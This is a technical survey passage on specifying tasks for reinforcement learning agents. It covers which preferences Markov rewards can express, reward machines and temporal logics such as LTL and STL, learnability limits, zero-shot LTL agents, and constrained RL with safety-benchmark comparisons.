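Suppose both good policies are optimal, with value V*. The left side is then 2V*, so the values of the two bad policies also add up to 2V*. Neither value can exceed the maximum, V*, so both equal V*. Therefore any reward that makes both good policies optimal also makes both bad ones optimal.

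Alice's task still can't be written as a reward function if she requires only that each good policy have a higher value than each bad one, and lets the good policies differ in value. The left side of the equation would then have to be larger than the right. The weaker requirement does make a difference for other tasks. Suppose she accepts every policy except 22, which uses test 2 at both sites. If 11, 12 and 21 had equal values, the equation would give 22 the same value. But a reward of 1 for each use of test 1 gives them values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and gives 22 a value of 0.

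### Finding a reward by linear programming

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It relies on the fact used in the proof, that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are the policy's discounted visits to each combination of state and action, which the algorithm can calculate from the transition rules. The rewards are the unknowns, and every requirement on the ranking becomes a linear equation or inequality:

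1. Calculate the discounted visits for each acceptable policy, and for each "fringe" policy, which is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
3. Require that value to exceed the value of every fringe policy by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need an upper and lower bound, since doubling them all would double ε.)
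5. If the largest ε is above 0, output the rewards. Otherwise, report that no Markov reward expresses the task.

Comparing against the fringe is enough because a learner can turn any policy into an optimal one by a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe before entering the acceptable set. That fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy, so a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the fringe ranks them above all other policies. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 policies, but two acceptable policies have at most 16 fringe neighbours. For the inspector, the fringe consists of 11 and 22, and the largest possible ε is 0.

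Similar programs handle orderings of policies and of trajectories. All run in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the list of requirements. That list can be very long, since ten states and three actions allow 59,049 policies. If Alice may use only a fixed set of reward values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

The researchers used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. They built small environments, usually with four states, three actions and random transition rules, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't confined to contrived cases, but people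 don't choose tasks at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real designer would encounter one.

In another experiment, an agent learned to cross a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 percent chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies. With the reward from the linear program, the agent quickly learned to match one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close but never fully matched either, because that reward makes different policies optimal. The designed reward's advantage is expected, since Alice had to know the acceptable policies to calculate it. The method is therefore more useful for checking whether a suitable reward exists than for getting an agent to discover a solution nobody knows yet.

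### The same task in several environments

The algorithm extends to several environments by pooling their requirements. The pooled requirements may have no solution even when each environment's requirements have one. In an example from Abel and colleagues, Bob should take action 1 in state X and action 2 in state Y. In one environment, action 1 keeps him where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state, so if he behaves correctly he ends up in X and stays there. A reward of 1 in X and −1 in Y expresses the task. In the other environment the actions have the opposite effects, so correct behaviour keeps him in Y instead, and the reward has to be reversed.

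This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If Alice can reward combinations of state and action, she can reward action 1 in X and action 2 in Y, which works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspected that similar cases exist for these rewards. Skalse and Abate later proved that they do, using instructions about what an agent must remain able to do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state".

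Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. For example, a robot might have to avoid rooms it can't get back from, in a building where some doors lock behind it. A designer can penalize those rooms in any one building, but moving one lock changes which rooms they are, and the old penalties then describe a different task. They prove that every modal task has an equivalent reward in each environment, but that none has a reward that works in all environments, except tasks that don't really depend on what is possible. A designer with an accurate map could generate the list of rooms to penalize automatically, so the result matters most when the map is missing or wrong, as it often is where reinforcement learning is used.

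### Several aims and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including those that choose actions at random. They prove that, under this standard, a single reward can combine several aims only as a weighted sum.

Suppose a relief van can take ten parcels to the north of a city or ten to the south, and its operator judges a policy by the expected deliveries to the worse-served district. Always going to the same district scores 0, while tossing a coin scores 5, because each district can then expect five parcels. Under any reward function, however, the coin toss is worth the average of the two trips, so it can't be worth more than both. The same theorem rules out strict priorities among aims and, except in trivial cases, maximizing one reward while keeping another above a threshold. The threshold case is a constrained decision process, which has its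 own methods.

Risk causes a different problem. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 to a 50 percent chance of 11, even though the gamble has a higher average, 5.5. Economists represent this caution by applying a function that grows more and more slowly, such as the square root, to the total. The guaranteed option then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a function when γ is at least 0.5. This is because two rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories the same way have returns that differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, so they also rank every gamble the same way.

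This is because one more unit raises the square root by 1 if the agent has earned 0 so far, but by only 0.41 if it has earned 1. A Markov reward must be the same in both cases unless the state records the total.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other side and asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over the agent's possible histories. Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

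- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four are enough to give every history h a utility u(h), such that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. They also give each step a reward, which is the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. In general, calculating that reward requires a complete memory of the run.

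A fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Take two possible continuations, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to change by a factor that depends only on t and lies between 0 and 1:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward expresses it, with a discount that may vary from step to step. They also formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

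The inspector's task breaks the fifth axiom. After test 1 at site A, test 2 is better at site B, and after test 2 at site A, test 1 is better. The test at site A reverses the preference at site B, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that. A preference between policies that differ only in unreachable states fails at an earlier stage, because the policies produce identical histories and this definition allows no preference between them.

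| Preference | Axiom it breaks | How to express it |
|---|---|---|
| Different tests at A and B | temporal γ-indifference | add the last test to the state |
| Square root of the total | temporal γ-indifference | add the total so far to the state |
| Worse-served district | independence | keep two separate rewards |
| Average cost within a budget | independence and continuity | constrained decision process |
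| No added risk of disaster at any price | continuity | rewards in strict order of priority |

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) addresses the case in the last row, where an outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other benefit. No finite penalty can express this. With a penalty of 1,000,000, an agent will accept a risk of just under one in a million to gain a single unit of reward. Shakerinava and colleagues instead use two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else, and compare the second only when the first is tied. They show that optimal policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, unlike optimal policies in constrained decision processes.

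Strict priority is an extreme demand, though. If every useful action carries a slightly different risk, ties almost never occur and the second number hardly ever matters. A designer who would accept a tiny risk for a large enough benefit doesn't have this preference, and a large penalty specifies their goal more accurately.

Other critics question completeness, the assumption that any two goals can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means denying that any goals are incomparable, as some philosophers believe justice and mercy to be. Having many goals is not an objection in itself, because a fixed rule can reduce several biological drives to one number. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes this and attributes the difficulty to the form a drive takes.

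### Adding history to the state

A common reply to the expressivity theorems is that the author has left something out of the state. If the inspector's state at site B includes the test used at site A, a Markov reward function can reward test 2 after test 1 and test 1 after test 2. On the grid, recording the previous direction is enough. For the cautious gambler, the state can include the total so far, and the reward at each step is then the increase in the square root of that total.

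*Rewarding Behaviors*, a 1990s paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, covers rewards that depend on the past. In one example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. Even "reach the goal once" can require memory, because a reward for every step in the goal state encourages the agent to stay there, while a reward for the first arrival alone depends on whether the agent has been there before. The paper's algorithm takes rewards attached to statements about the past and adds enough memory to the state to make the rewards Markov. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one.

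The repair works only when the missing information is in the history. It doesn't help the relief van, because the value of a coin toss between two complete histories is still the average of their values. It also doesn't help the robot among the locking doors, because a record of the robot's past locations doesn't show which places it could still reach.

Memory also multiplies the number of states. Recording the previous direction turns a grid of 100 squares into about 400 states, which is manageable. If the state records the complete history, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. Bacchus and colleagues show that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. If a reward depends on whether something was true exactly n steps ago, the agent has to remember the last n steps, which can require 2ⁿ versions of each state, or more than a million when n is 20.

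With these extra states, an agent learning by trial and error needs more experience. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) studies tasks whose memory is a small finite-state machine, called a reward machine. According to the paper, treating every combination of state and memory as a new state leads to large regret, meaning the reward an agent loses while it is still learning.

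Much of this extra learning is avoidable, because the memory affects the agent's reward but not how the environment behaves. Moving left from a given square has the same result whichever direction the agent came from, so the agent needn't learn it four times. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) presents an algorithm, QR-Max, that learns the environment's transition rules separately from the memory and reuses them. It guarantees near-optimal behaviour after less experience than R-Max, an older method, does when applied to the combined states.

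## How can a task that unfolds over time be specified?

A reward can depend on the past if the state includes the right memory, but someone has to decide what the agent should remember. The instruction "fetch coffee, then go to the office, and never step on the plants" combines an order of events with a ban, and the robot's position at any one moment doesn't show whether it has followed both. Temporal logic expresses such instructions exactly, and a program can work out from the formula what the agent has to remember.

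### From an instruction to a formula

The most common version is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer programs. Its basic units are propositions, such as "the robot is at the office", which are true or false in each state. A labelling function reads the state and lists the propositions that are true. A run therefore produces a sequence of lists, and an LTL formula is true or false of the whole sequence. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), LTL has four main operators:

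| Formula | Reading | True when |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next a | a is true at the next step |
| F a | eventually a | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a | always a | a is true now and at every later step |
| a U b | a until b | b is true at some step, and a is true at every step before it |

Operators can be nested. `F G a` means that from some point on, `a` is always true, and `G F a` means that `a` is true infinitely often. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control problems with these operators in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Balancing a pole on a cart is `G up`, driving a car to the top of a hill is `F goal`, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is `F G up`.

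The coffee instruction takes four steps to translate:

1. Choose the propositions: coffee, office and plant, each true when the robot stands on a square of that kind.
2. "Fetch coffee" becomes F coffee.
3. "Then go to the office" goes inside the first operator, giving F (coffee ∧ F office). The simpler F coffee ∧ F office would also accept a robot that visits the office first and the coffee machine afterwards.
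4. "Never step on the plants" becomes G ¬plant.

The result is

F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant.

The ban in this formula has no end, so a robot that delivers the coffee and tramples a plant a year later has violated it. If the author wants the ban to last only until the delivery, the formula is

¬plant U (coffee ∧ (¬plant U office)).

Both versions let the robot pass through the office on its way to the coffee, though the English wording doesn't specify whether it can. People may or may not notice such differences when they read a formula.

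### From a formula to a reward machine

A program can monitor the second formula by tracking what the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start, that is the whole formula. Once the robot has the coffee, only ¬plant U office remains. Reaching the office then satisfies the formula, while stepping on a plant makes success impossible. These stages are the states of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them according to what it reads. The last three columns of the table give the next state for each kind of square, except empty squares, which don't change the state.

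| State | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Coffee | Office | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | ¬plant U (coffee ∧ (¬plant U office)) | has coffee | no coffee | failed |
| has coffee | ¬plant U office | has coffee | done | failed |
| done | true | done | done | done |
| failed | false | failed | failed | failed |

Tasks that never end need a different test of success, since no final state marks their completion. A Büchi automaton accepts any run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. For a robot that must patrol rooms A and B forever, the automaton could visit its accepting state each time the robot completes a round. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton.

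Reward machines are finite automata that also output rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) develops an idea they first proposed in 2018. Its example is almost the same coffee errand, with breakable decorations instead of plants. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office with the coffee and 0 otherwise. Because it gives the reward on the transition into the end state, "done" and "failed" can share that state, which leaves three states in total. People can write such a machine directly or generate it from a formula, and an agent can sometimes infer one from demonstrations.

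Reward machines can represent loops, alternatives and subtasks that may come in any order, but they can't count without limit because they have only finitely many states. For example, no reward machine can give a reward equal to the number of times the robot has visited a room if that number can grow indefinitely.

### Ordinary learning on combined states

On a grid of 100 squares, the robot's best move depends on its square and on whether it has the coffee. The product construction therefore pairs every square with every machine state, which gives 100 × 3 = 300 combined states. At each step, the robot moves according to the environment's rules, the labelling function reads the new square, and the machine changes state accordingly. The reward is Markov on the combined states. The program only has to keep the machine's current state up to date, without listing all 300 combined states in advance.

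Any standard learning method works on the combined states. One of the simplest, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The robot can move in four directions, and the errand is still under way in 200 of the combined states, so there are 800 estimates to learn.

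Toro Icarte and colleagues speed this up by giving the agent access to the machine. If the robot walks into the office without coffee, plain Q-learning learns only that it can't get coffee there. With the machine, the agent can also calculate what the same move would have earned in the "has coffee" state, so it can learn the way to the office at the same time. They call these calculated steps counterfactual experiences, and prove that Q-learning with them still converges to an optimal policy.

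The second method learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, such as getting the coffee, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns faster at first but can settle on a worse solution. For example, the policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another is much closer to the office.

In the office world, the researchers ran 60 trials in which an agent had to learn four errands at once. The counterfactual method quickly reached optimal performance on all four, well ahead of plain Q-learning. The gap was wider on ten tasks in a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. To make a bridge, for instance, the agent must get iron and wood and visit a factory.

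In one experiment, a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, it averaged 9 laps with counterfactual experiences and about 6 with separate policies, which made it run at full speed to each point and overshoot. The standard method applied to the combined states was no better than random after 30 million steps. Separate policies did better than counterfactual experiences when the robot had to run a long way in one direction past a series of markers. They got it there in under 90 steps, while counterfactual experiences took 120 steps in some runs and were unreliable. Counterfactual experiences help only if the agent sometimes happens to do what the other machine states require.

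### Deadlines and margins

LTL counts steps and treats each proposition as simply true or false. It has no compact way to write a deadline: "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms. Signal temporal logic, or STL, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds time intervals and numerical thresholds. The goal of the earlier driving task, to pass position 10 within 5 seconds with energy to spare, becomes

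F[0,5] (position > 10 ∧ energy > 0).

STL also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a run meets or misses the formula. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) lists the standard rules:

- "x > c" scores x − c;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the lower of the two scores;
- "eventually" takes the highest score in the interval;
- "always" takes the lowest score in the interval.

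Suppose the vehicle runs at a constant power of 2. After 4.5 seconds it has used 9 of its 10 units of energy and reached position 11, so both parts of the goal score 1. Earlier the position score is lower, and later the energy score is lower, so the best moment in the interval gives the run a score of 1. The same calculation for other plans gives:

| Plan | Robustness | What limits the score |
|---|---|---|
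| Constant power 0.15 | −5.11 | position 4.89 at the deadline |
| Power 10 until the tank is empty, then coast | 0 | no energy left |
| Constant power 2 | 1.00 | position and energy equally |
| Power 10 for 0.6 s, then coast | 3.76 | position 13.76 at the deadline |

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a run is guaranteed to satisfy the formula if its score is positive and to violate it if its score is negative. A score of exactly 0, like that of the second plan, doesn't show whether the run satisfies the formula.

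The score is also a safety margin. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as roughly how far a signal can change before success becomes failure or vice versa. The run at power 2 has a score of 1, so it would still succeed if the position and energy were both off by a little less than 1 unit. A separate score covers timing. The vehicle reaches position 10 after 4.16 seconds, so the plan can tolerate a delay of 0.84 seconds.

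A learner can use robustness to see which of two failed runs came closer to success, which a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure doesn't show. But robustness compares distances with amounts of energy. If the author measured energy in kilojoules, 4 joules to spare would count as 0.004, and energy would almost always decide the score. The author therefore has to choose scales that make the margins comparable. The score also reflects only the critical moment of a run. In an example from *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a robot must always stay within range of a wifi router, and its score depends only on its greatest distance from the router.

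### What no learner can guarantee

An agent that knows the transition rules can calculate how likely each policy is to satisfy a formula. A learner has to estimate this from samples, and Yang and colleagues prove that for most LTL formulas, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

A standard criterion for learning is called "probably approximately correct". A learner meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy's chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment. A theorem states that a formula has such a learner if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always safe" doesn't, because no finite run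 can confirm it. "Eventually reach the goal" doesn't either, because no finite run can rule it out.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In the first, an agent is in a room with two buttons. Each press of one button has a small probability p of opening a door to a room that is safe forever, and each press of the other has the same probability of opening a trapdoor. Otherwise nothing happens. The second environment is the same, except that the buttons are swapped. The task is never to fall through the trapdoor.

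Let p be 1 in 10,000. An agent that keeps pressing the wrong button has a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 presses, a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000, and about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 100,000. In the long run it is certain to fall. A learner that rounded p down to 0 would conclude that the same policy was certain to be safe. A tiny error in the transition rules can therefore change the computed probability that a formula about all future time holds from 0 to 1.

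Until a door opens, the two environments produce identical data, and the learner can only guess which button is safe. The chance of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. In at least one of the two environments, a guess is wrong at least half the time. To keep the chance of error below δ, the learner needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For 95 percent confidence, this comes to 22 presses if p is 1 in 10, about 23,000 if p is 1 in 10,000, and 2.3 million if p is 1 in a million. No fixed number of samples is enough for every value of p. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula without a fixed horizon by relabelling the states of a similar pair of environments. They also ran several existing algorithms on such problems, and the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

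There are several ways round the theorem, each with a price:

- **A finite horizon.** "Safe for 1,000 steps" is learnable, but the wrong button passes this test 90 percent of the time, and nothing after step 1,000 counts.
- **Discounting.** Suppose an agent earns 1 for each safe step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The safe button is then worth 100 and the wrong one about 99. A learner can easily come within 1 percent of the best value, because the objective barely distinguishes permanent safety from eventual disaster.
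- **A known lower bound on transition probabilities.** If no possible transition is rarer than 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 uneventful presses are strong evidence that a button does nothing. Somebody has to know the bound, though, and the guarantee fails if it is wrong.
- **A best-effort bound.** Some algorithms stop when their time runs out and report how far from optimal the policy might be. The reported gap can be 100 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all.

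A designer who can't accept any of these can use a shield, a component outside the learner that blocks dangerous actions but needs its own model of the dangers. The theorem is about guarantees that cover every environment, so it doesn't imply that a learner will do badly in a particular one. Agents trained on LTL tasks often do well in tests.

### Agents that follow unseen formulas

A reward machine usually serves one task or a fixed list of tasks. Other researchers train a single agent to satisfy any formula over a given set of propositions, including formulas it has never encountered. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains its agent on random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, with a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for hitting something forbidden. When the agent is given a formula, a program builds the formula's Büchi automaton and lists the paths that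 lead to success. The agent follows the path it estimates to have the highest value, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. Training discounts every step, so the agent may accept a slightly lower chance of success to finish sooner.

DeepLTL succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of runs on 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments. The success rates of two earlier methods varied more. LTL2Action, which reads the formula's structure directly, succeeded in 7 to 100 percent of runs, and GCRL-LTL, which pursues one proposition at a time, succeeded in 0 to 100 percent.

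*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent generalizes better if it attends only to the current subgoal. The agent never receives a sequence of subgoals, so long sequences can't confuse it. The paper's method, GenZ-LTL, also treats "avoid" as a hard constraint during training instead of a penalty. On four groups of formulas, it averaged 95 to 99 percent success, compared with 76 to 91 percent for DeepLTL.

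*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026), a broader test by the same group, separates formulas like those used in training from unfamiliar kinds. In a grid of letters, DeepLTL's score fell from 83 percent on the familiar kinds to 70 percent on the unfamiliar ones, GenZ-LTL's from 98 to 94, and LTL2Action's from 59 to 1. Endless patrols of the same grid, with some letters forbidden, were harder to carry out safely. DeepLTL hit a forbidden letter in 37 percent of runs, and GenZ-LTL in 3 percent.

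Working on one subgoal at a time can fail when an early choice affects a later step. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) test this in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* with a robot that moves among coloured zones, where entering a purple zone makes every green zone disappear. On three tasks that required planning around this, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49 to 65 percent of runs. Their method, StructLTL, which describes each step of the path as a short logical formula and takes later steps into account, succeeded in 92 to 94 percent.

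Each group's method did best in its own tests, so a comparison in shared code is more informative. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, rewrote six methods this way, including SemLTL, another recent one that gives the agent the whole task. They trained each ten times per environment, and measured these average success rates on tasks that can be finished:

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
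|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | – |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| GenZ-LTL, filtered observations | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |

GenZ-LTL's near-perfect scores depend on a hand-written filter that reduces what the agent observes to "where to go" and "what to avoid". The filter doesn't work in the warehouse, where the robot carries objects and several propositions can be true at once. Without the filter, GenZ-LTL's success rate with the robot arm drops from 100 percent to 45 percent (±22 points).

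The same study tests planning ahead on its own by making the agent choose between two one-way conveyor belts, only one of which leads to the final goal. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL chose correctly half the time, no better than chance, while the methods that receive the whole task generally kept high success rates even when the goal that determined the right belt was 32 steps down the list. But receiving the whole task doesn't guarantee that an agent uses it. SemLTL, for example, succeeded in only 67.5 percent of runs in the environment with the vanishing green zones. Adding propositions hurt the performance of every method except GenZ-LTL with its filter, and StructLTL's success with the robot arm fell sharply once there were more than nine propositions.

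All six methods need an accurate labelling function supplied from outside. In a simulation, the program has a record of whether the robot is in the green zone, but a real robot has to work it out from its sensors. If it mistakes a plant for a doormat, it can satisfy G ¬plant according to its labels while trampling the plant. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) has the agent learn the labels and the tasks together, using only the rewards for satisfying or violating whole formulas. In a Minecraft-like world, the labels became reliable within the first 5 percent of training, and the agent did almost as well as one given the correct labels from the start, including on unseen formulas. The agent learned the labels more readily from tasks with something to avoid, because every violation gave it a signal, whereas a task without a ban gave one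 only when the agent completed all of it.

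## How are limits on resources, errors and side effects written down?

A temporal formula such as "never step on the plants" rules something out completely, but many limits are quantities, such as a budget, a tolerated error rate or a number of minutes in a dangerous place. The writer of such a limit has to state what the number applies to, because "at most 2" can permit a policy under one reading and forbid it under another.

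### Four readings of "at most 2"

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes every day. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but takes the robot through a crowded square for 3 minutes. The slow route earns 6 and crosses the square in 1 minute. The operator sets a limit of 2 minutes in the square. If C is the total cost of a run, here the minutes in the square, the limit has at least four readings:

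| Reading | Condition | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over runs | E[C] ≤ 2 | each route half the time | 8 |
| Probability of a breach, here 10% | P(C > 2) ≤ 0.1 | fast route one day in ten | 6.4 |
| Worst case | C ≤ 2 in every run | always the slow route | 6 |
| Every step | each step costs at most 2 | always the fast route | 10 |

In the last row, a step lasts one minute, so no step can have a cost above 1 and the limit has no effect. A limit at every step suits quantities such as speed or temperature, which can be too high at a single moment. A limit on the average suits quantities that even out over time, such as fuel use. It is a poor way to limit injuries, since the best policy in the first row exceeds the limit on half of all days and still meets the specification.

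Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven formulas for safety constraints and show which can replace others. For example, the probability of ever entering a forbidden area can't exceed the average number of steps spent there. A designer who wants at most a 1 percent chance of entry can therefore require an average of at most 0.01 steps in the area, which is easier to work with. This substitute is safe but can be far too strict. A policy that enters the area in 1 percent of runs and then stays for 50 steps meets the original limit, but its average of 0.5 steps is 50 times the substitute limit.

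Designers can also limit the average cost of the worst few percent of runs. Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention this variant in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The half-and-half policy fails a limit of 2 on the worst 10 percent, because each of those runs has a cost of 3.

### A price for each unit of cost

Reinforcement learning mostly uses the average reading, because average costs add up in the same way as average rewards. Its standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds one or more cost functions c to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with a limit d. The agent's problem is to

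maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The discount factor γ applies to costs as well as rewards, so the limit is lenient about late harm.

The usual way to solve the problem is to subtract a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward for each unit of cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that, for a fixed λ, any ordinary learning method can maximize the new reward r − λc. In the example, the fast route is worth 10 − 3λ and the slow one 6 − λ. The two are equal when λ is 2, and the fast route is better below that value and the slow one above it.

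To find the right price, take the value of the better route and add back λ × 2 for the permitted cost:

- for λ up to 2: 10 − 3λ + 2λ = 10 − λ;
- for λ from 2 upwards: 6 − λ + 2λ = 6 + λ.

For any λ ≥ 0, no policy that keeps to the limit can earn more than this total. The bound is tightest at λ = 2, where the total is 8. Taking each route half the time earns exactly 8 and averages the permitted 2 minutes, so it is the best permitted policy. The multiplier also shows how much the operator would gain from a slightly looser limit. Raising the limit from 2 minutes to 2.1 would let the robot use the fast route 55 percent of the time and earn 8.2, a gain of 2 per extra minute.

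An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites Altman's theorem that a finite problem with one constraint has an optimal policy that randomly mixes two deterministic ones.

A fixed penalty can't replace the limit here. With a penalty of 1.9 the robot always takes the fast route, and with 2.1 it always takes the slow one. At exactly 2, every mixture of the two is equally good, including those that break the limit. Ray and colleagues add the practical objection that a designer can't check before training which penalty matches the intended limit. If the penalty is too small the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing.

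Critics of constrained learning object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and can get it wrong as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

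### How well trained agents keep to their limits

A learner doesn't know λ in advance, so it typically raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. A learner that always took the better of the two routes would never settle. With λ just under 2, it would take the fast route, and the cost of 3 would push λ just above 2. It would then take the slow route, and λ would fall again. The average cost over training could be close to 2 minutes, even though every policy along the way was either over the limit or more cautious than necessary.

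Researchers test such methods on simulated robots. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), robots perform tasks in randomly arranged surroundings, and encounters with hazards are scored separately from the task. Ray and colleagues, who built it, compared methods that adjust a multiplier gradually with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates the penalty from scratch at every update, and were surprised that CPO did worse.

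*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to more robots and tasks. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, exceeded the limit in all 20 navigation tasks, once by a factor of 33. PPO with a multiplier kept its average cost within the limit in 14 of them, and CPO in 8. Some of the agents that complied did almost nothing. In one task, where a four-legged robot had to walk to a series of goals, PPO with a multiplier incurred no cost but earned only 5 percent of the reward that plain PPO did.

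In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every method for 500 million steps, with ten repetitions, and called a policy safe if its average cost per run was below 25. The table gives the share of tasks in which each method was safe, and the number of the 24 task versions in which it earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

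| Method | How it treats cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | adjusts a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | adjusts a multiplier with a feedback controller | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
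| P3O | raises a penalty while the limit is broken | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | restricts each change of policy | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

PPOCost's decline supports the argument against fixed penalties, since the same penalty was nearly always enough at Level 1 but usually failed at Level 3. PPOLag was the most reliable method on the harder levels but earned low rewards, while P3O earned more but broke the limit more often. Camera images made the tasks harder, and on five of the eight, no method learned anything useful from them, not even plain PPO.

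The figures in the table describe finished policies. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks evaluate only finished policies, although an agent that trains in the real world can cause damage while learning. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the average cost over all of training. Ji and colleagues found that costs swung around the limit during training, more widely with a multiplier than with CPO, and that a feedback controller like PPOPID's reduced the swings.

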